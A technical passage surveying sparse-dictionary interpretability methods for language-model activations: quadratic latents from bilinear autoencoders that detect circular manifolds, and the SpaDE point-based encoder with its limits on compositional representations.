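Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds with Bilinear Autoencoders*, make each latent a quadratic function of the activation vector instead. If $u$ and $v$ are the two axes of a circle, a quadratic latent can compute

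$$(u\cdot x)^2 + (v\cdot x)^2 = r^2$$

where $r$ is the distance from the centre. One latent can therefore detect that a vector lies on the circle, whatever its position. An ordinary latent cannot do this because it always prefers one direction.

Finding the position is harder. The other quadratic combinations of the two axes are

$$(u\cdot x)^2 - (v\cdot x)^2 = r^2\cos 2\theta, \qquad 2(u\cdot x)(v\cdot x) = r^2\sin 2\theta$$

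Multiplying a circle's axes by themselves or each other doubles the angle. On a circle of period 10, these products repeat every five numbers, so they are the same for 2 and 7. To separate the two digits, a latent would have to multiply one of the axes by something outside the circle, such as a direction that is active on every number. Quadratic latents suit shapes that a quadratic equation can describe, including each circle of the number helix, but the equation for a circle doesn't determine where on it a number lies.

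Hindupur and colleagues argue that every encoder assumes some geometry. They propose an encoder called SpaDE, which measures how close a vector is to a set of learned points. Its activations cannot be negative and must add up to one, so the reconstruction is a weighted average of a few nearby points. This seems natural for a curve, since points placed along it can follow its bends and need not share a centre.

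Bhalla and colleagues prove that such points work poorly when a vector encodes several things at once. Suppose a vector is the sum of a part for the number and a part for its context, with 100 numbers and 20 contexts. A dictionary of directions can represent every combination with 120 latents by adding one for the number and one for the context. If no number's part is an average of the others, and the same is true of the contexts, a dictionary of points needs 2,000 points for exact reconstruction, including separate ones for 47 as a price and 47 as an age. The method therefore works best when one quantity accounts for most of the vector, which is rarely true in a language model. In their comparison on Llama, SpaDE explained about 62% of the variance, while the ordinary autoencoders explained at least 84%.
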